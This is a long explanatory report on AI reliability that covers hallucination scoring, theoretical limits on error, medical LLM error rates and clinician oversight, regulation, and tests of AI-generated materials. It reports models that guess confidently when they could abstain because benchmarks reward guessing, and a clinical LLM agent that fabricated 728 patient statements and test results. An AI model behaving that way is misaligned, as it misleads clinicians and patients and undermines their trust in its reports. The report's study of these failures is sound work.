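Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess when they could abstain because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even its scoring rules could rank a fair answer with factual errors above an honest refusal.

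On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although o4-mini made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

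The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the tester subtracts

t/(1 − t)

points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.2 points and should answer. A hospital that considers a wrong dose 99 times as bad as a right one is good would set the threshold at 99%.

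Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams. The new part is to tell the model what they are. Kalai and colleagues tested this with a simple way of reducing hallucinations: the model answers twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. They scored each model without and then with this step:

| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
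|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On the usual measure, a developer who added the step would have seen every model get worse. With the penalty stated, every model improved.

The results for larger penalties are more worrying. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the extra step, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. These models now have successors, and SimpleQA is full of obscure facts, but a 9-point penalty is still low for a setting such as a hospital pharmacy.

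The experiment shows that the new scoring would reward developers for reducing hallucinations, but not how far hallucinations would fall if they trained for it. That depends on how well a model can estimate its own chance of being right. If it is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time, then with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, its estimated gain is 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses 0.2 on average. Users also rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues admit, so someone would have to choose one for them.

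### Karpowicz's four properties

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) looks for the source of hallucination inside the model, treating the parts of an LLM as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. Ideally, the parts would report their knowledge truthfully, the combined answer would be no more confident than that knowledge justifies, every relevant part would contribute, and the answer would be the best the available knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that under certain conditions no way of combining the parts can achieve all four at once.

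One version of the theorem builds on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics and applies when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. Another applies when the parts give different probabilities to the word that comes next. Suppose one part gives that word 90%, another gives it 10%, and the model averages them to 50%. The usual penalty for a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The penalties for the two parts are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, but the penalty for the combined forecast is only 0.69. Karpowicz treats the difference as confidence that the parts did not supply. If the parts agree, the difference disappears. A third version concerns the way a transformer adds up its internal signals, and there a gap always remains under the accounting rule Karpowicz chooses.

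Karpowicz acknowledges that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer, and that dividing the model into different parts changes the gap without changing the output. A panel of weather forecasters who averaged their predictions would show the same gap, and people usually regard the gap as a reason to average.

The paper's example suggests that a hospital could accept the trade-off. Someone asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model has information about the talks but not the outcome. It can invent an agreement, or it can report that the two countries were negotiating and that it has no information about the result. Karpowicz objects that users may find the second answer unsatisfying, but a doctor who asked about a missing test result would want to be told what is known and that the result is missing.

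Karpowicz also proves that a program can check whether an answer goes beyond what a body of approved evidence implies, provided the evidence and the rules of inference are simple enough for a computer to decide what follows from them. A hospital could check a discharge summary against the patient's record this way. But if the record gives the wrong blood group, a summary that repeats the error can still pass the check.

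### What no model can know from its input

Majumdar's reliability ceiling, R*, is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes. The proof that no model can exceed it uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing the input can lose information about the right output but can't add any. The ceiling therefore applies to models of any architecture or size.

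A model's accuracy can be higher than the ceiling, R*. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a disease, so the diagnosis is uncertain by one bit before anyone examines them. If the notes always make one diagnosis 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and R* is 0.53, but a model that always chose the likelier diagnosis would be right 90% of the time.

Majumdar divides the shortfall into two parts:

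1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ,

where δᵣ is uncertainty that more context could resolve and δᵤ is ambiguity in the task itself. Suppose a biopsy would make the diagnosis 99% certain. It would raise the ceiling from 0.53 to 0.92, so most of the shortfall was missing information. Some of the rest may be ambiguity, if pathologists disagree about whether a borderline growth counts as the disease at all. Majumdar proves that search, examples and tools can raise the ceiling by no more than δᵣ.

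Missing information and ambiguity can both cause errors in a discharge summary. The list of drugs has a right answer, but two good doctors may mention different details of the patient's stay. A developer who scored the model against one doctor's summary would count some of those differences as errors, and no improvement to the model would remove those errors.

In practice, a hospital could use the split between avoidable and unavoidable error to decide whether to buy a better model or a better test. This is hard because nobody knows the true distribution of diagnoses given a set of notes. Someone would have to estimate the highest achievable accuracy from data, with the usual problems of small samples and a changing patient population.

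### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that LLMs are unreliable because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each step is 99.9% reliable, only 37% of 1,000-step answers are free of errors. This compounding of errors is one of LeCun's reasons for wanting to replace LLMs with world models.

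The arithmetic of compounding errors is right, but at 99.99% accuracy per step, about 90% of 1,000-step answers contain no errors. The argument would establish a limit on LLMs only if something kept the error rate per step from falling, and the formula gives no reason why it can't fall.

It also treats errors as independent. In real texts they may cluster, because one misunderstanding leads to several wrong sentences. If a model still averages one error per 1,000 steps but its errors always come in bursts of ten, it produces one burst per 10,000 steps on average, and about 90% of 1,000-step texts contain no errors.

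Correction makes an even bigger difference. If a model or a separate checker finds and repairs 95% of errors before they affect the answer, the error rate per step falls from 0.1% to 0.005%, and 95% of the answers are correct. A reasoning model can write a wrong intermediate step, detect the contradiction and start again. A program that uses Lean can reject a faulty proof step before the model builds on it.

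Majumdar gives LeCun's argument a more careful form. If every step has at least a probability ε of a fatal error, the chance that an output of length L is acceptable is at most

γ(L) · e^(−εL),

where γ(L), which is never above 1, accounts for the way earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. With ε at 0.001, L at 1,000 and γ at 1, this gives the same 37%. A harmless change of wording doesn't count as an error, which is an improvement on counting wrong tokens. But the proof assumes that later text can never repair an earlier mistake, so it doesn't cover a model that corrects itself. Majumdar treats correction separately and shows that a checker that resets the output reduces the damage from earlier errors.

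Majumdar also argues that code resists compounding errors better than poetry, because most errors in code affect only nearby lines, while a poem's rhymes and images connect distant ones. This is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. Its lower limit for code also shrinks exponentially with length, so code could in theory degrade as fast as poetry.

LeCun's argument is still a useful warning about long tasks in which nobody notices the mistakes. If an agent reads a child's weight as 20 kilograms when the notes say 20 pounds, the child will receive more than twice the right dose even if every later step of the calculation is correct. Rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake, so a person or program has to check the weight against the notes.

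### Which systems the results bind

| Result | Systems it binds | What lifts or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Some truth defeats every program | Any computer program that must answer unlimited questions | A finite task, outside knowledge or abstention |
| Learning without assumptions takes enormous amounts of data | Every learning system | Knowledge of how the task is structured |
| Errors match the share of once-mentioned facts | Calibrated models that answer whether or not they have the fact | Abstention, or looking the fact up |
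| The four properties conflict | Systems that combine parts in the ways Karpowicz describes | Agreement among the parts, or giving up one property |
| The reliability ceiling | Every system, including a doctor with the same notes | More context, except where the task is ambiguous |
| Errors compound with length | Any system that works in many steps without correction | Correction, or errors that cluster |

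Missing information limits every learning system. No LLM, world model or doctor can reliably state a patient's potassium level if nobody has measured it. But a system that lacks a fact makes an error only if it answers anyway. For this reason, the bound on once-mentioned facts applies only to models that cannot decline to answer. This bound is the only result here that predicts an error rate from the training data.

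Abstaining also has drawbacks, which depend on the use. An LLM that drafts a discharge summary can leave a blank for the doctor to fill in. A program that balances a power grid has to make a decision every second, and leaving the settings alone counts as one, so it can abstain only if another controller is ready to take over.

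## How often medical models err and whether clinicians catch it

None of these theorems gives an error rate for a hospital's own notes or advice, so researchers have to count the errors. The rates they report range from about 1% to more than 60%, largely because they count different things. Some count false sentences in a note, and others count tests missing from a treatment plan. The rates also depend on whether the model was writing up an ordinary consultation or answering a question designed to cause errors.

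### Harm in advice on 100 cases

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested models on the kind of question that general doctors send to specialists. They took 100 cases from Stanford's electronic consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details that could have identified a patient. They then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, such as ordering a blood test or stopping a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

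A rating of 7 to 9 means that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 1 to 3 means that the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings in between are uncertain, so neither choice counts as an error. Ratings of 1 and 9 mean that the error would cause severe harm, but it counts as severe only if all three physicians agree. An LLM-based program compared each model's written advice with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

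In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, with blue skin and unstable blood pressure, but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5's answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, which Wu and colleagues give as an example of a weaker one, was to go ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

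One study focused on 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, which is worse than any of the models. A patient who cannot see a specialist might therefore be better off with a model's advice than with none.

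These figures come from cases hard enough for a doctor to have asked a specialist, and they rate the potential harm to someone who follows the advice and does nothing else, so they do not show that a model would severely harm up to a quarter of patients. The grading program was also strict, often recording an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the absolute rates.

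The four clinical tools did better than the general LLMs. In a study from NYU Langone, however, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all outperformed two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to JMIR and TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The two studies used different tests, and a hospital choosing between a clinical tool and a general LLM can learn little from the label "clinical".

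### Invented facts and missing ones

In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four specialised for medicine on seven tasks. They define a medical hallucination as a statement that is false, illogical or unsupported by evidence in a way that could change a clinical decision. The median general model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, and the median medical model 51.3%.

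They conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and good reasoning more than from specialised training. That may be right, but four medical models are a small sample. Medical models are also often much smaller than the general ones they compete with, and the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of specialisation. The medical models it covers were trained on medical text, so the results are little evidence about tools that look up the literature.

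Asking the models to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events. For example, a model that has learned that penicillin can cause a rash may attribute a patient's rash to the drug even though the rash began the week before the first dose. Kalai and colleagues' bound on facts that appear only once in the training data does not explain such a mistake, because the model has all the facts it needs.

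Writing a summary should be easier than giving advice, since the facts are already in the conversation. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors in LLM-written summaries of consultations. All seven authors have ties to Tortus AI, a London company that develops software for this task. Respan (2026), a software vendor, reports that they found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Clinicians rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, but only 16.7% of the omissions. A fifth of the hallucinations were in the plan section of the note, which sets out what staff should do next.

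The 1.47% is a share of sentences, so the share of notes with a hallucination is higher. If each note has 20 sentences and hallucinations occur independently, about 26% of notes will contain at least one, and about 12% will contain a major one. These shares would be lower if hallucinations cluster in a few notes.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, reports published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested a model on data from elsewhere and only one analysed the risk to patients. Some high rates in other work come from tests designed to mislead the model. In one test described by Respan, researchers planted a false fact in the prompt, and the models hallucinated in 65.9% of cases, or 44.2% after a one-line warning. This weakness matters to clinics because referral letters also contain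 mistakes, though these are rarely deliberate.

Patients also ask LLMs questions directly. Draelos and colleagues asked four models 222 such questions and found that 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026).

| Study | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Advice with a potentially severe error | 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |
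| Draelos and colleagues | An unsafe answer to a patient | 5% to 13% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues | An answer with a hallucination | 23.4% for the median general model, 48.7% for the median medical one |
| Asgari and colleagues | An invented statement in a summary | 1.47% of sentences |

### Predictions that change with the patient's race

A model can also treat similar patients differently, which an ordinary accuracy test may not detect. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, October 2026) described MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on fairness, privacy, truthfulness, resilience and robustness. Researchers including Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia tested 16 LLMs, which consistently did better on ordinary medical knowledge questions than on MedGuard.

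To test fairness, the researchers wrote several versions of a case that differed only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, and asked each model to predict the risk of death or the likely cost of care. A model passed if its prediction stayed the same. The average score on race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. Instructing the models to behave safely improved results slightly and inconsistently. Five medical professionals answered 200 of the questions and on average did better than the four models chosen for comparison, especially on fairness and resistance to manipulation.

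The result on race is worrying, but the test for sex is debatable. Women live longer than men on average, and doctors use risk calculators that take sex into account, so a model that gives a man and a woman different risks may be right. Random variation could also lower the scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often give different results when they repeat the same task, and a model that did so here could fail the test without any bias towards a group. A hospital could distinguish bias from random variation by running the identical case several times and comparing how much the answers vary with the differences between groups.

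### Whether clinicians notice

In most current uses, a clinician reads the model's output before it affects a patient. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026), a physician, asks whether physicians can carry that responsibility. Ashoo divides checking an answer into three steps: confirming that the sources exist, confirming that the model interpreted them correctly, and deciding whether the conclusion follows for this patient. The last step can take as long as working out the answer without AI.

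Ashoo reports on a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. The clinicians did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better.

A randomised trial in *NEJM AI* suggests that AI errors can mislead even physicians trained to use AI. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. According to Ashoo, this group scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 90% for the group with error-free suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT,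 so if the errors affected only them, their scores fell by about 20 points. The trial compared erroneous suggestions with error-free ones, so it does not show how either group would have done without AI.

Citations can make a model's errors harder to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

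In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no source supported the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and because physicians rated the sources themselves, those already convinced by the LLM's answer may have rated its sources more generously. Still, the result fits Karnatak and colleagues' argument that a list of citations does not give users enough access to the basis of an answer.

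The results for narrower tools are better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a program that classifies images of lung tissue. The program's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 12 of those 120, pathologists accepted the wrong prediction in a way that would have harmed the patient had the case been live. The paper reports this as 0.2% of all readings, but it is 10% of the readings where the program was wrong. The overall rate is low mainly because the program seldom errs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another study of pathologists, found a rate of about 7% for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse.

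### What is left after review

Suppose a health service produces a million notes a year with an LLM, and 1% of them, or 10,000, contain a harmful error. If clinicians catch 70% of these errors, 3,000 remain. Other catch rates give very different totals:

| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Harmful errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Review of notes from speech-recognition software | About 1,200 |
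| 70% | The example above | 3,000 |
| 15.8% | Junior clinicians looking for hallucinations | About 8,400 |

*For the record*, a review of software that turns conversations into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors in LLM notes, because an LLM's false sentences usually read as well as its true ones. Speech-recognition software often makes more obvious mistakes, such as a nonsensical word in the middle of a sentence.

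Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page. This is a serious problem if omissions cause most of the severe harm, as they did in Wu and colleagues' test. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful errors are omissions, and clinicians catch 80% of false statements but only 20% of omissions. They would catch 3,200 errors and miss 6,800. In a test that planted only false statements in the notes, the same clinicians would catch 80% of the errors.

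Review also takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a million notes would take 75,000 hours. A clinic that bought the software to save time will be tempted to spend less time on review.

An automatic filter doesn't get tired, but it has to be very good if each case contains several errors. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested an LLM agent that fabricated 728 patient statements and test results, about 3.4 per case. A second model blocked 532 of them, or 73%. The other 196 affected the diagnosis in 69.6% of cases. If a filter has a 73% chance of catching each error, and each case has 3.4 errors, at least one will get through in about two thirds of cases, which is close to the observed share. A later version of the agent made fewer errors and had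 a better filter, and the share of affected cases fell to 36%.

Wu and colleagues also had LLMs review one another's advice. Models improved more when they reviewed the work of a different company's model than their own, presumably because they shared fewer blind spots. The strength of the model that wrote the final version mattered more, and some combinations did no better than the best model alone.

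### Effects on answers

Doctors may miss an LLM's errors, but using one may also help them avoid errors they would make alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials by Goh, Everett and their colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In the second, it improved their treatment plans, but they took longer. In the third, from 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in any of the three trials.

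Wu and colleagues ran a similar trial on their 100 cases. They had 101 American generalist physicians write plans for six cases each: two with ordinary reference sources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than the leading LLMs did alone. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and left out many appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had adopted all of those recommendations, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4, so they evidently knew things that the model had missed.

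Some of those omissions may have been sensible. The scoring did not account for cost, so a physician who left out a fifth test because the first four would probably be enough lost points. Physicians with AI wrote more complete plans in the trial, which is a benefit if omissions are the main danger, but the trial involved no patients and so could not measure effects on health.

### Effects on patients

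The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors. Penda added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its medical records system. It runs in the background and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

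The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The team included staff of Penda and of OpenAI, whose GPT-4o powered the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of their visits that triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

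In a later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients over 12 weeks in 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

In the raw figures, treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group than in the control group. But clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. Zimmerman, for example, had 1,088 in the AI group and 401 in the control group. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw comparison makes AI look worse than it is. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range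 from 13 fewer to one more. So AI Consult may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

The records again improved much more clearly than the patients' health. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. One possible explanation is that about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so better decisions could help only a few of them within two weeks. Another is that the tool improved the notes, which the experts used to judge care, more than the care itself.

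The trial also tested human review under ordinary working conditions. Experts examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. As most of the advice was good, clinicians seem to have erred mainly by ignoring it, as the physicians in Wu and colleagues' trial did. Training hospital staff to be more suspicious of AI might make this worse.

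Nobody attributed a death or hospitalisation to the AI tool. But the AI group had only about 4,700 patients, so the true rate of serious harm could still be one in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospitalisations would take more than 100,000 patients.

### What the mammography trial adds

The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, included about 106,000 women. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the AI program, compared with 73.8% without it. But even this trial was too small to settle its most important question for patients, whether the program reduces cancers diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues found that these cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

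MASAI shows that a health system can run a large randomised trial of AI in ordinary care, and that human readers with AI can do better than human readers alone. It helped a great deal that every woman had the same kind of examination for the same disease.

None of this carries over to an LLM, even one used in the same clinic. A trial of an LLM that advises on rashes, chest pain and contraception would need a different outcome measure for each, and averaging them could hide a serious weakness in one. Agweyu and colleagues faced this problem when choosing a single measure of success for all of primary care. MASAI does, however, give an idea of how much work a convincing answer would take.

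By the time researchers have that answer, the model may be out of date. The Penda trial tested GPT-4o in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. The researchers call their result a benchmark for its time. A newer model might help patients more, but nobody has shown this with patients.

### How regulators treat these systems

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. A program that reads mammograms therefore needs the FDA's permission, while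 one that answers a doctor's written question and cites its sources might not need it.

So the law requires the least evidence where it assumes that a doctor will catch the errors. To be exempt, a product must allow a doctor to review the basis of its advice, but the studies of junior clinicians and dermatology physicians measured whether they actually did. Citations help a product qualify for the exemption, yet in Chanda and colleagues' study, a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer made physicians more likely to accept it. General chatbots mostly fall outside the rules because their makers do not sell them for diagnosis, although many patients use them for it.

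The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable exemption. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An outside body must assess it before the maker can sell it. The EU's AI Act treats such devices as high-risk and requires makers to design them so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028.

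Both systems developed around products that change slowly. The FDA can approve a plan for specified changes in advance, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one. This works well for a mammography program that its maker retrains on new images. It is harder to apply to a tool like AI Consult, which Penda designed so that it could replace the underlying LLM with any other. After such a replacement, a regulator would have to decide how much of the evidence about the old model still applies to the new one. Nabla, a company that sells a note-writing assistant, hopes to use world models to build systems that regulators could certify more easily.

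## What happens when AI-generated materials are tested

The best-known tests of AI-generated materials have been small, and chemists have argued for years about what some of the samples were. A model's errors should still be easier to count in materials science than in the other two domains, because a laboratory can make a suggested material and measure it without putting a patient at risk.

### From a generated structure to a usable material

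Most crystals generated by models such as MatterGen will never become useful materials, so researchers eliminate them in stages, starting with the test that takes the fewest resources.

Researchers usually begin with a learned model that quickly estimates the energy of each structure. They then recalculate the energies of the structures that pass this screen using density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method of calculating how electrons behave in a material. They compare each result with the lowest energy the same atoms could reach by forming known compounds. On a graph of energy against composition, these lowest energies form a boundary called the convex hull. A crystal that lies 0.05 electronvolts (eV) per atom above the hull would release that much energy by breaking down into those compounds.

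The hull changes as chemists learn of more competing crystals. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, checked 1,024 of MatterGen's crystals and counted those less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull as stable. By that standard 75% were stable, but only 3% were below the hull, compared with 13% when the hull was based on a smaller database of known crystals.

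Some margin is reasonable because many real materials are above the hull. Diamond, for example, has a higher energy than graphite but does not turn into it at room temperature. *GEM-x* (2026) notes that the usable margin varies considerably between chemical systems, so any fixed threshold will reject some crystals that a laboratory could make and accept others that it could not. DFT calculations can also be wrong. They put LaMnO₃, an oxide that chemists have often made, 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, so MatterGen's threshold would reject it.

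The most disputed errors concern disorder. In many real crystals, similar elements share the same sites at random, but DFT calculations normally give every atom a fixed place and assume a temperature of absolute zero. Heat favours disorder. If two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, their disorder lowers the free energy by

kT ln 2

per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,300 kelvin, a plausible temperature for making an oxide, this is about 0.08 eV. If an orderly arrangement saves less energy than that, the crystal will tend to form in a disordered state, although the calculation shows the ordered version as the stable one.

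| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screening by a learned model | Structures with far too much energy | Errors in the calculations it learned from |
| Quantum-mechanical calculation | Crystals that would release energy by breaking down | Disorder, unknown competitors, the lack of a workable recipe |
| Synthesis | Recipes that fail | Whether another recipe would have worked |
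| Characterisation | A sample with the wrong structure or composition | Differences too small for the instrument |
| Qualification for service | Corrosion, fatigue, variation between batches | Failures too rare or too slow to appear in the tests |

### Google DeepMind's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023, Merchant and Cubuk announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that Google DeepMind's GNoME program had found 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. GNoME learned to predict which of many computer-made candidates were stable. Its developers checked the best ones with DFT and used the results to train it further. GNoME is not strictly a generative model, but its output had to pass the same later steps as MatterGen's.

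In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful. They picked ten entries at random from the list of stable crystals and matched each to a known structure. Ten is a small sample, but if half the list had no known counterpart, the chance of matching all ten would be about one in a thousand. They also found that more than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, contained highly radioactive elements such as plutonium and actinium, which is so rare that a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of it.

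They also found signs that GNoME had treated disordered crystals as ordered. Two rare-earth metals with nearly the same size and charge usually mix at random, but GNoME's list often gave each its own sites, which makes a crystal less symmetric. The four most common symmetry types on the list, which account for about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the main database of experimentally determined inorganic crystals, only one lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures.

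According to a 2025 feature in *Nature*, the chemist Johannes Margraf and colleagues trained a model on experimental structures to predict disorder, and estimated that 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable crystals would be disordered in reality. Cubuk, who had by then left DeepMind, accepted that many would be, and described GNoME as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. A DeepMind spokesperson pointed out that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds. That shows some of the predictions were right, but the success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other predicted compounds researchers tried and failed to make.

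A project involving Meta avoided the problem of stability by starting with more than 8,000 porous crystals that chemists had already reported making. It predicted that over 100 of them would bind carbon dioxide strongly enough to help remove it from the air, but the computational chemist Berend Smit said that these candidates were not viable for this purpose. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) argues that materials science has too little data, and synthesis is too complex, for the approach that transformed image and language generation to work.

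### A-Lab and its correction

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its software chose ingredients and temperatures by analogy with published recipes, and its robots mixed the powders, heated them and X-rayed the products. If less than half of a product was the target compound, another program revised the recipe. The team originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

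The controversy was mostly about the X-ray step. X-rays scatter from a powdered crystal in a pattern of peaks, and researchers adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected that a good fit does not prove that a compound is new, since a known compound or a mixture might fit just as well. X-rays scatter from electrons, so if two elements have similar numbers of electrons, the pattern may not show whether they occupy separate sites in the crystal (ordered) or are mixed randomly across the same sites (disordered). Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials, and that about two thirds of its reported successes were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds it was trying to make.

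In January 2026 the A-Lab team published an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data and reclassified four others as inconclusive, which left 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, told *Nature* that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

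Ceder's argument supports the claim that A-Lab can make compounds for which it has no recipe, but not that it discovered new ones, so the 63% is a success rate for synthesis only. Properties calculated for an ordered crystal may not hold for a disordered one.

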